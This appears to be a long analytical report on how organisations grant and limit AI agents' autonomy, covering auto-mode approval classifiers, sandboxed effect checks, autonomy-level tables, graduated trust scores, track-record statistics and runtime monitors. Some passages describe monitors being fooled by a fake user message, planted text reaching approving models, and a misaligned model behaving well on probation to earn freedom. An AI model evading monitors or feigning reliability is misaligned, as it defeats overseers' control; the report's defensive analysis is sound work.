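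The second group, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), looked at harm hidden in the code that a command runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, they point out that the same command to clear old build files can delete harmless leftovers in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. They built 102 tasks where a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each is paired with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of ordinary development requests that lead to harm if the agent carries them out carelessly.

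The group proposes a rival system, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records its effects. An LLM then judges those effects. Caper keeps the changes if the LLM approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

| System | SABER: tasks ending in harm | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: tasks ending in harm | Hidden harm: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
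| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% |

Auto mode prevented only a small part of the harm here and reduced the number of tasks completed safely. These figures do not describe the product as Anthropic sells it, because the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The runs without approval also used different agent software. The last two rows are more comparable because only the approval step differs between them, but they come from Caper's inventors.

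Stricter instructions would not have fixed the problem. Wu and colleagues' own approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it was given the conversation and the command but no record of effects, and 1.0% when it was also given the record. Having a model predict the effects also reduced harm, but false blocks stayed at 61.8% because the command's effects were still uncertain.

Caper's sandbox adds about half a second to each allowed command, on top of the approving model's median decision time of 3.2 seconds. Without the record of effects, the same model takes about as long and costs only slightly less per task. Caper relies on the sandbox to contain whatever the command does, and on the command behaving the same way in the sandbox as it does when its effects matter. But a malicious program could detect the sandbox or delay the damage. Caper's record can also carry planted text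 to the approving model, a risk Anthropic avoids by withholding tool results. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who tries this.

### After the wider rollout

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three plans, and that Enterprise customers would follow after their administrators were notified. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs and organisations using Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode. In an unattended run, Claude Code therefore blocks anything that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

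If Claude tries to delete the user's home directory or another critical folder, and Claude Code recognises the command, it asks the user instead of leaving the decision to the classifier. If the user doesn't answer within two minutes, Claude Code blocks the deletion. It also refuses an action when the classifier's server returns no verdict.

Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The engineers at Gusto and Nuro chose the mode and knew when to leave it, but many people who now start in it have never chosen a permission mode. If those people stay in auto mode for production work, it will be less safe for them than earlier users' results suggest.

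## Autonomy in levels: written authority tables and permissions earned by track record

Developers who start in auto mode because it is the default give an agent considerable autonomy without deciding to. An organisation can instead write down how independently an agent may act, who is responsible for it and what would change its level of autonomy. Granting autonomy this way usually relies on the trust assumption that an agent's test results or past behaviour show how it will behave next.

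### Five roles for the user

Engineers graded automation by level long before LLMs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the newer five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's remaining role. That paper illustrates the levels with a user who wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

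| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries and summarises pages on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work. The user can edit the plan, divide up the tasks and take over at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. |
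| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something that requires approval. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision. The user can read the logs and switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, because the model, tools and computer are the same at every level. They also separate autonomy from what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, which gives it high autonomy but very little power.

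A level's number means little without its definition. At L3 on this scale, the agent still consults its user, but in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026), an L3 agent acts entirely alone within set limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this level A3 and has a higher level, A4, at which the agent may also delegate authority to other agents. The names of levels can mislead too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists one scale where the AI is the "consultant" and helps only when a person calls on it, and another where the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. A company that writes "level 3" into a policy should also write what the agent may do on its own.

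Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model, prompts, tools or operating environment. To find an agent's level, testers would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If its success rate fell below a threshold, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it met the threshold. The agent's level would correspond to the least help it needed to do so.

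This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, not whether it will ask for help. An agent that never stops to ask and gets a third of its tasks wrong would fail the first round and receive a low level, although in use it would act as independently as a better agent. An evaluator would also have to check that the agent stops where it should. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question for L4, since an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. They add that an L4 agent is about as risky as an L5 agent if only a simple approval separates them. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so the two levels may often be similarly risky in practice.

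### One row for a refund agent

An agent may need different levels of autonomy for different actions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. It can read every mailbox without damaging anything, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message. Zeltser wants organisations to record the level chosen for each action in one table. He cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which only 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security under a strict policy, while another 39% said they used it informally with no policy.

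The table has one row for each workflow where an agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. In a summary for SANS, Zeltser distinguishes five kinds of action (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each its own level:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- **Supervised:** the AI carries out each action after a person approves it.
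- **Conditional:** the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- **Independent:** the AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

He considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because the agent can then act without anyone approving the individual action.

Zeltser wrote the guide for security teams but says the same columns work elsewhere. Here is an invented row for the shop whose agent reads customers' emails and issues refunds. A separate program refuses any refund above $50, and the shop pays about 40 refunds a day, averaging $25.

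| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Refunds for goods that arrived damaged |
| Autonomy | Read orders and emails: Independent. Write case notes: Independent. Send replies: Conditional, only to the address on the order. Spend: Conditional up to $50, with one refund per order and $1,000 a day in total; Advisory above any of these limits. Delete: Manual. |
| Accountable person | The head of customer service, by name |
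| Gate | The payment system holds each refund for one working day. An employee checks ten at random and can cancel any of them. |
| Residual risk | Dishonest customers or planted instructions may obtain refunds of up to $50 each. The daily limit caps the loss at $1,000 a day. |
| Reevaluation trigger | Two wrong refunds among the month's checks; a new model version; a new refund policy; in any case 31 May 2027 |

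Spending has two levels because a mistaken $400 refund costs more than a mistaken $40 one. The limit of one refund per order stops the agent from paying a $400 claim in eight parts. The hold gives the shop time to cancel a mistaken refund, which would be hard to reverse once the money had left. Zeltser recommends the same approach for the phishing agent, which can quarantine messages instead of deleting them so that an administrator can restore any it removed wrongly. The hold has to last a working day, because a 24-hour hold would release Saturday's refunds before anyone looked at them.

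The employee checks about 200 refunds a month. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the chance of finding at least two in a month, enough to set off the trigger, is about 60%. If 5% are wrong, the employee will almost certainly find two. The shop would notice a serious decline within a month but might take several months to notice a small one.

A written row restricts the agent only once somebody enforces it, through software settings where possible and manual checks otherwise. The shop can enforce its spending limits in code, but not the condition that goods arrived damaged. The expiry date guards against the kind of neglect in the invented case of a procurement agent whose broad permissions nobody reviewed after launch. The shop should also decide what happens if nobody renews the row. If the agent drops back to Supervised, customers still get refunds, but an employee has to approve each one.

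### What Singapore asks deployers to set and record

Singapore's government published a framework for such decisions on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. MDDI's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

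IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks deployers to assess how much harm a mistake could do and how likely one is. It suggests factors for each, such as whether the action is reversible and whether the agent reads outside material. It then advises deployers to limit the agent's tools, give it a written procedure for routine work and prepare a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers access controls to instructions in a prompt.

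The framework goes further than Zeltser's row on identity. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department and listed in a central register. Its logs should show whether it acted independently or for a particular user, and users should not be able to give it more access than they have themselves. If the refund agent used an employee's login, nobody could tell from the payment log which refunds the employee had issued. IMDA also wants authorisations to last for a limited time or a single session. For example, the company Terminal 3 authorises each monthly run of its payroll agent separately and caps the total transfer.

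IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which deployers should consider requiring human approval. It also describes arrangements where an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount, so the shop's $50 limit seems compatible with the framework, although a strict reading of the list alone would require an employee to approve every $10 refund.

Deployers should also record how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long reviews take. Few rejections may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, as IMDA warns, or equally that the agent is doing well. The shop could get better evidence by occasionally giving reviewers a refund request it knows is wrong, as Anthropic did with its testers' commands.

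In IMDA's case study, the automation company Dayos used a risk assessment to set its agent's level of autonomy for each type of internal IT request. It scored each type on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets and requests for access, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

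Dayos classifies everything in the first group as fully reversible, which seems wrong for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but cannot undo what the employee read in the meantime. Before it acts, the agent asks the person who made the request to confirm it. That person can tell whether the agent understood them, but has no reason to object to getting more access than they should have.

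IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It also wants a review when something relevant changes, such as the model, a tool or the law. A small change to a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. The organisation needs a record of why it granted a level of autonomy so that it knows what to review.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

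An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Feng and colleagues describe a common form, the safety case, which sets out the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. An assurance case for the refund agent needs at least two claims, which depend on very different evidence.

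| | Spending limit | Correct refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No refund exceeds $50. | Fewer than 1% of refunds go to customers who are not entitled to them. |
| Argument | Every payment passes through a program that refuses larger amounts. | The agent decided a random sample correctly, and later cases will resemble the sample. |
| Evidence | The program's code, and tests at $50.00 and $50.01 | 300 random refunds, all of which employees judged correct |
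| Assumptions | The agent has no other way to pay and cannot change the program. | Employees can recognise a wrong refund. The model, task and customers stay the same. |

An engineer can check the assumptions about the spending limit by inspecting the payment system. The assumptions about correct refunds are harder to check and more likely to fail. If employees judge each claim from the same email and photograph that the agent saw, a customer who sends an old photograph of a broken vase deceives both the employees and the agent. The agent's record then shows no mistake, and the shop keeps paying false claims. Asking some customers to return the goods would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the photograph.

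Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that attackers can take advantage when people treat narrow evidence as proof of something broader. A passing test, for example, is evidence only about the behaviour it exercises. Dykstra is most concerned about evidence that comes from the process it is meant to justify, such as a coding agent's own tests of its own patch. He recommends recording the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdrawing the conclusion when one of them fails. He also suggests measuring "invalidation latency", in effect how long that withdrawal takes. If the shop's provider replaces the model on Monday and the shop finds out on Friday, the agent has spent four days at an autonomy level that nobody has current evidence for.

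Software can monitor some assumptions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles that emphasises defining the conditions a system is designed for, detecting when it has left them and falling back to safe behaviour. For the shop, a sudden tripling of claims might mean a faulty product or organised fraud. Either way, the new claims differ from the ones employees checked, so the payment system could return the agent to Supervised until someone has looked into the increase.

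Tuan and Sanyal propose a formal version of the grant, called an operational envelope. It lists the agent's permitted actions, its subject areas, the safety properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply and the autonomy level. An agent at a higher level has to pass more tests, with a higher pass mark. The tests produce a certificate for one version of the agent, with a verdict of Approved, Conditional or Rejected.

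The value of such a certificate depends on what the tests cover. Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios from a structured description of each industry's rules and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. The scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for the usual method of inventing different types of customer. The improvement over asking a model for test scenarios was not statistically reliable. An agent could therefore pass every test even though more than half of the requirements were never tested, so a certificate should list the ones that were.

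### AWS's graduated autonomy

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a way to adjust an agent's permissions automatically. The pattern is built from AWS's own products, and the article reports no results from using it. After each action, the system scores the agent on five measures and combines them into a score from 0 to 100, covering the latest 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. The score decides the agent's tier, but every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in testing.

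| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with audits afterwards only |

An agent moves up a tier more slowly than it moves down. To enter a tier, its score must stay at least five points above that tier's minimum for the whole 50-action window, so promotion from T2 to T3 requires a score of 76. The agent then keeps T3 until its score falls to 71. This gap prevents an agent near the boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. An agent also moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a separate minimum or the system detects a prompt injection.

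AWS keeps each agent's current tier and history in DynamoDB, its database service. A gateway between the agent and its tools applies rules that depend on the tier. As in Progent, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it, so AWS promotes an agent by removing a forbidding rule. The agent cannot get an exception by arguing for one. But anyone who can alter the tier record or the scores can change the agent's permissions, so the database and the scoring software are part of the trusted computing base.

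The safety minimum prevents an agent from offsetting dangerous behaviour with good results elsewhere, but AWS describes no such minimum for accuracy. Suppose the accuracy score is the percentage of tasks done correctly, and an agent scores 100 on the other four measures. With 85% accuracy, its total is 0.25 × 85 + 75 = 96.25, which is enough to enter T4. It could then get about a third of its tasks wrong and still score above 91. A shop that used this score for refunds would need to add an accuracy minimum.

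Some of the inputs also deserve caution. The compliance score depends partly on how well the agent reasons before it acts, but an agent might argue for a bad action, which is why Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its classifier. Operators' rejections limit the safety score, so an agent with 30% of its proposals rejected can score at most 70, but this limit never applies if reviewers approve everything. AWS does insert some synthetic cases with known correct behaviour, which test the agent without relying on reviewers' attention.

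The injection rule may even help an attacker. The system checks the agent's tool calls for known injection phrases. If a customer emails a complaint containing one and the refund agent copies the complaint into its case notes, the agent could lose a tier even though it never obeyed the instruction. A few such emails might stop it from paying refunds. That is safer than paying an attacker, but the shop would need employees ready to take over refunds.

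AWS tests each new prompt, configuration or set of tool definitions before release, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. AWS's post does not specify whether an approved version keeps its predecessor's tier or starts again at T1. Zeltser would reopen the decision on an agent's autonomy after any significant change to the model or version, because the agent earned that autonomy under the old one.

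### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed n runs without a failure. If each run independently has the same chance p of failing, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

So 300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. AWS's window of 50 actions would support only a rate below about 6%, even if all 50 were clean. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of completing 300 clean runs by luck, so a company that tries 20 such agents should expect to promote one of them by mistake.

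A 1% failure rate may be good enough for the refund agent. If 1% of its 40 daily refunds are wrong, at $25 each, the shop loses about $10 a day. The employee checks ten refunds a day, so 300 clean checks take six weeks, but 3,000 would take 300 working days, which is more than a year. For an action that could lose $10,000, a 1% failure rate would cost $100 per action on average. p has to be under 0.02% to bring this below the $2 cost of a human check in the earlier example, and supporting that rate would take 15,000 clean runs.

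This assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(d·n). Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught failures at that rate, 300 actions without a rejection would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 7%.

The runs must also be independent and similar to future ones. Running 30 test cases ten times each gives much less information than running 300 different cases. Cases that look alike can also differ in an important feature. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, a trial where its answers have no effect. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with the UN's sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. Testing more names without diacritics would not have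 revealed this fault.

The old model's record can't establish how a new version will perform, because the new version may be better on average and still fail on cases the old one handled well. If the shop's provider replaces the model every four months, the employee can check only about 850 refunds per version, so the record can never support a claim much stronger than "below 0.4%". The shop could gather evidence faster by running thousands of saved cases through the new version with payments switched off. This would show how it handles last year's customers, but not a new kind of fraud.

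A track record is also less useful when the task changes. An agent that has only read files has no record of changing them, so promoting it from AWS's T1 to T2 relies on a guess that it will write as reliably as it reads. Under Zeltser's system, an agent that moves from Supervised to Conditional does the same work without the approval, so its record is much more relevant. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 falls between these two cases. The agent's work stays the same, but the larger sum will attract people who would not have bothered to lie for $50.

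An agent's track record is least reliable as a guide to its future behavior when the agent is under attack. Someone who finds one email that deceives the agent can send it repeatedly, and it may work nearly every time, whatever the record shows. Promotion also makes the agent a more valuable target. In principle, a misaligned model could behave well during probation to gain more freedom, and no number of clean runs before the promotion would rule this out. Feng and colleagues ask how designers could detect agents that exploit inattentive users to gain that freedom.

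### Earned autonomy and fixed ceilings

These limits matter less when mistakes are minor, visible and easy to undo. The refund shop can give the agent some autonomy and revoke it if the agent does poorly. A wrong decision would cost the shop a few refunds of at most $50 each. Waiting for certainty would cost more, because the shop would pay employees for months to approve refunds that the agent handles well. A fixed limit can also be badly chosen. The shop guessed at $50, and six weeks of checks are a better basis for deciding whether to keep that limit.

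A track record is a poor basis for deciding whether to let an agent take irreversible actions. The agent is demoted only after a failure, when it may, for example, have already deleted the customer database. Irreversible actions are also rare, so a record builds up slowly. They made up 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and at that rate an agent would need about 37,500 calls to accumulate 300 of them. Any failures along the way would cause real losses. Sandbox trials avoid those losses but depend on the sandbox being realistic.

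A fixed ceiling limits an agent regardless of its record. AWS's top tier has no such ceiling by default, since an agent there has full access. The system saves the current state before each action to help recovery, but this cannot recall a sent email or payment. Because rules that forbid an action always override rules that allow it, a deployer could add a rule against deleting customers' accounts and keep it in place when the agent is promoted. Dayos does not let its agent handle production deployments or security changes. It plans to reconsider specific cases when safeguards improve, such as when other agents can verify the work, so a high score alone would not be enough.

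Ceilings on an agent's authority create work for employees, who have to approve or carry out whatever the agent isn't allowed to do alone. These employees also make mistakes.

Sometimes a deployer can change the action instead. Zeltser, for example, would let the phishing agent handle routine removals alone if removed emails went to a quarantine folder. The refund shop could raise its limit to $75 after six clean weeks, because the one-day hold would still apply. However good the agent's record, the shop should not let it send refunds to a card other than the one the customer paid with, because one successful planted instruction could then redirect other customers' money.

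## Scores or mandatory conditions: two formal rules for allowing an action

In AWS's graduated autonomy, an agent can get a third of its tasks wrong and still keep the highest tier, because high scores on other measures offset its mistakes. The same problem can arise when software decides whether to allow a single action. A designer can combine the evidence about the action into one score and compare it with a threshold, which relies on the numbers being accurate. Another option is to list conditions that must all hold, but this depends on somebody having thought of the right ones. Two recent proposals express these approaches as formulas.

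### A ratio of trust to risk

Systems often grant a permission once, at installation or login, and leave it in place whatever the agent reads afterwards. In *SoK*, their survey of agent security, Shi and colleagues (a different Shi from Progent's) propose a fresh calculation before every action. The system allows the action when

(T_B · T_I) / R ≥ θ.

T_B is trust in the agent's beliefs, meaning the information in its context window. T_I is trust in its intention, meaning the tool call it plans to make. R is the damage the action could do, and θ is a threshold that can vary with the setting. In the survey's examples, T_B, T_I and R all lie between 0 and 1.

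Suppose an agent is about to email a quotation to a customer. The prices come from the company's own database, so T_B is 0.9. The agent uses the company's email tool, so T_I is also 0.9, and R is 0.6 because nobody can recall a sent email. The ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.35. If the agent took the prices from an unfamiliar website, T_B might fall to 0.5 and the ratio to 0.75. An ordinary permission to send email would allow both messages.

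The full proposal has two thresholds. The agent acts alone if the ratio reaches the higher one, and the system asks the user if the ratio is between the two and refuses the action if it is below the lower one. With thresholds of 1.2 and 1.0, the agent sends the first quotation and the system refuses the second. If T_B were 0.75, the ratio would be about 1.13 and the user would have to decide.

In the formula, T_B is the product of three scores, for the reliability of the sources, the model's certainty, and how consistently the model reaches the same belief when asked repeatedly. T_I is the product of two scores, for the tool's origin and the safety of what the tool is likely to return. R is the largest of three scores, for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the damage could spread. Taking the largest makes sense because deleting a public document is still permanent, even though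 the document isn't confidential.

Multiplying the trust scores makes the decision depend on how many parts the designer has divided trust into. If all five components are 0.9, their product is about 0.59 and the ratio for the email is 0.98, so the system refuses it. If the designer had scored T_B and T_I directly at 0.9 each, the system would have allowed the email.

### Where the numbers come from

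Shi and colleagues suggest a different way to obtain each of most of the scores. The first score could come from a ranking of sources, the second from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, and the third from repeated questioning. The formula treats these scores as interchangeable, but nobody has shown that 0.9 on one scale means the same as 0.9 on another.

The survey applies the ratio to a reported incident from December 2025. An AI agent built into the Doubao phone tapped the screen faster than a human could to secure tickets and flash-sale items for its users, and services such as WeChat and Alipay froze many accounts because they mistook the users for bots. The survey assigns 1.0 to trust in the user's instruction, 0.9 to the intention, 0.2 to the robotic tapping and 0.9 to the risk. The ratio is 0.2, well below a threshold of 1.2, so the system would have stopped the agent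 or slowed its tapping. Tapping at a perfectly human pace would raise the ratio only to 1.0 × 0.9 × 1.0 / 0.9 = 1.0, still below the threshold. With these numbers, the system could not have let the agent buy tickets on its own, however it tapped.

In the second example, an advertisement contains hidden text telling an agent to transfer money. The web page's low reliability and the mismatch with what the user was doing reduce the ratio to 0.027, against a threshold of 1.5. Because the risk is 1.0, the ratio could never exceed 1.0, so the score in effect bans unsupervised transfers. An ordinary permission rule would express that ban more clearly. Under the survey's definition, the system should refuse when the ratio is this low, but in the example it asks the user whether to proceed. The difference matters because people often approve dangerous requests.

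Shi and colleagues chose these numbers knowing what the system should stop, so the examples illustrate the formula but don't test it. They present their framework as a way to organise research, not as a rigid guide.

The ratio also barely changes with small differences in trust that matter when losses are large. Suppose T_B · T_I is the probability that an action is right, and a wrong action costs $10,000. Raising this probability from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the average loss from $100 to $10 per action, but with R = 0.8, the ratio only rises from 1.24 to 1.25. The earlier formula for average loss, p·H, separates the two cases much better because it uses the probability of failure.

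An attacker may also be able to change a score. Zabolotnii cites a September 2026 research note by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The note describes an LLM monitor that scored tool calls out of 10, in a system that paused any call scoring 3 or more until a person decided. A fake user message reduced the average score of one harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3. The message worked because it was part of the text the monitor scored.

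### What the undecidability theorem covers

Shi and colleagues argue that fixed permissions cannot govern agents even in principle. They prove that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate its permissions. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. For any M and w, someone could write an agent that ignores outside instructions, runs M on w internally, and deletes the computer's root directory if and only if M stops. A perfect verifier would classify this agent as unsafe exactly when M stops, so it would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 is impossible.

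The theorem is about predicting what an agent will do, but a checker that examines each tool call doesn't need to predict. If M stops after a week, the agent requests the deletion and the checker refuses it. If M never stops, the agent never makes the request. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) makes the same distinction. Proving in advance that a program will never do something forbidden is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the program when it is about to break it.

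Such monitors have limits, which Schneider had worked out earlier in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where any violation becomes definite at a particular step. An example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to a second state that blocks all messages. It only has to store whether the program has read a file, and it needs no information about later steps.

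This also answers the survey's objection to context-aware checks. Shi and colleagues point out that a harmless command can prepare for a later deletion, and that predicting the whole sequence runs into the halting problem. But the checker can allow the first command and refuse the deletion when it comes, without predicting the sequence. They themselves conclude that permission management is the most practical way to obtain verifiable constraints.

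Some useful rules are not safety properties. Schneider's monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything except deliver after a customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver. A checker can refuse excessive refunds but cannot guarantee that every valid claim eventually gets paid. It also can't precisely enforce the rule that a secret must not influence a message, because whether it did depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. It has to enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on all messages after the agent reads a secret, which also blocks harmless messages.

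Even for safety properties, the program must be unable to bypass or alter the monitor. Hamlen and colleagues also distinguish failures caused by limited computing power from those caused by limited observation. Limited observation is usually the more important problem for agents. In the refund shop, for example, the payment checker cannot detect whether goods arrived broken.

Harm can also come from a sequence of calls that are each allowed, as with the duplicate invoices that passed Progent's rules. A monitor that remembers earlier calls could look for repeated payments. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that rules about how calls relate to one another can depend on text an attacker controls. For example, a rule against paying the same invoice number twice would fail if the supplier changed the number. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates runtime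 monitoring as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated improvement, but notes that its guarantees extend only one step or a short way ahead.

The theorem does matter when somebody approves a whole program and then lets it run without checking each operation, as Claude Code's auto mode can do with a script already in the repository. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates this situation with a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Its safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted. A test of a million steps would find nothing wrong, but would not prove the program safe.

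Programs like this are worst cases. Pérez-Acle concluded from simulations with 2.2 million random programs that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. A time limit on programs makes every such question answerable in principle, but a checker that is always right must run some programs for almost the whole limit. In practice, a gatekeeper can admit only the programs it can verify, which means refusing some safe ones, or it can run a program under a monitor that controls each operation.

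*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that call tools. A checker could enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, since it only has to add up amounts. To enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, it would need something that recognises personal data, such as an LLM or other classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. Scores and mandatory conditions are two ways of using such fallible judgements.

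### Runtime Assurance Contracts

Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract is a written policy for turning evidence into a decision about what an agent may do next. Under this policy, an action goes ahead only when

next step = act, and g₁ = g₂ = … = gₙ = 1,

where each g is a mandatory condition that applies to the action. A condition can pass (1), fail (0) or be unknown, and an unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does.

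The proposal has six basic conditions. The action must be within the agent's authority, or a reviewer must have approved it. The information behind it must be current and traceable, and the record of events must be complete. The model or tool must be cleared for this kind of task. Any required reviewer must be qualified and available in time, and no earlier failure may remain unresolved.

In one example, an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The order fails the condition that information must be current, so the agent has to refresh the list. A clinician must then review the order before a deadline. If no clinician is available, the order waits or the process stops, and a lack of response never counts as approval. An approval covers only the version that the clinician saw, so a changed dose needs new approval. The agent can retry only a set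 number of times.

Under this policy, the model's confidence can reduce the agent's autonomy but can never replace a condition. The trust-to-risk ratio includes certainty as a factor, so greater confidence can raise an action's ratio above the threshold. This makes a wrong belief more dangerous when the model is confident in it.

### When a weighted sum gives the same answer

Many systems use a simpler score than the ratio. They give each warning sign a weight, add up the weights of the signs that are present, and refuse the action when the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose a coding agent is about to write a file, and three detectors check for a location outside the permitted folder (weight 0.5), a password in the text (0.3) and a disabled test (0.2). If passing each check is instead a mandatory condition, a single warning is enough to refuse the action.

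| Warnings | Sum | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.2 | Mandatory conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Test | 0.2 | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Password | 0.3 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Folder | 0.5 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Password and test | 0.5 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Folder and test | 0.7 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
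| Folder and password | 0.8 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| All three | 1.0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

At a threshold of 0.6, the agent can write a password into a file and disable a test, as long as the file is in the right folder. At 0.3, it can still disable a test. The two rules agree in every row only at 0.2, the smallest weight.

Zabolotnii proves that this holds for any positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and any positive threshold τ, provided that both rules use the same yes-or-no detectors and that each warning occurs alone in at least one case. If τ is no greater than the smallest weight, any warning brings the sum to at least τ, so both rules refuse. When there is no warning, the sum is 0 and both allow the action. If τ is greater than some weight wⱼ, consider the case where only warning j is present. The sum is wⱼ, which is below τ, so the score rule allows an action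 that the conditions refuse. The two rules therefore agree on every case if and only if

0 < τ ≤ min(w₁, …, wₙ).

A threshold this low makes the weights irrelevant, because any single warning blocks the action. Weights are meant to let some warnings count less than others, so a designer who uses them has usually chosen a higher threshold. A higher threshold may be reasonable for a spam filter, but it is dangerous when one of the warnings is about a stolen password.

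Zabolotnii found a high threshold in an introductory example from a vendor of software that evaluates AI output. The example quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's login details scores 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38 if the other two probabilities are zero, so it gets through. Another guide from the same vendor gives each danger its own threshold.

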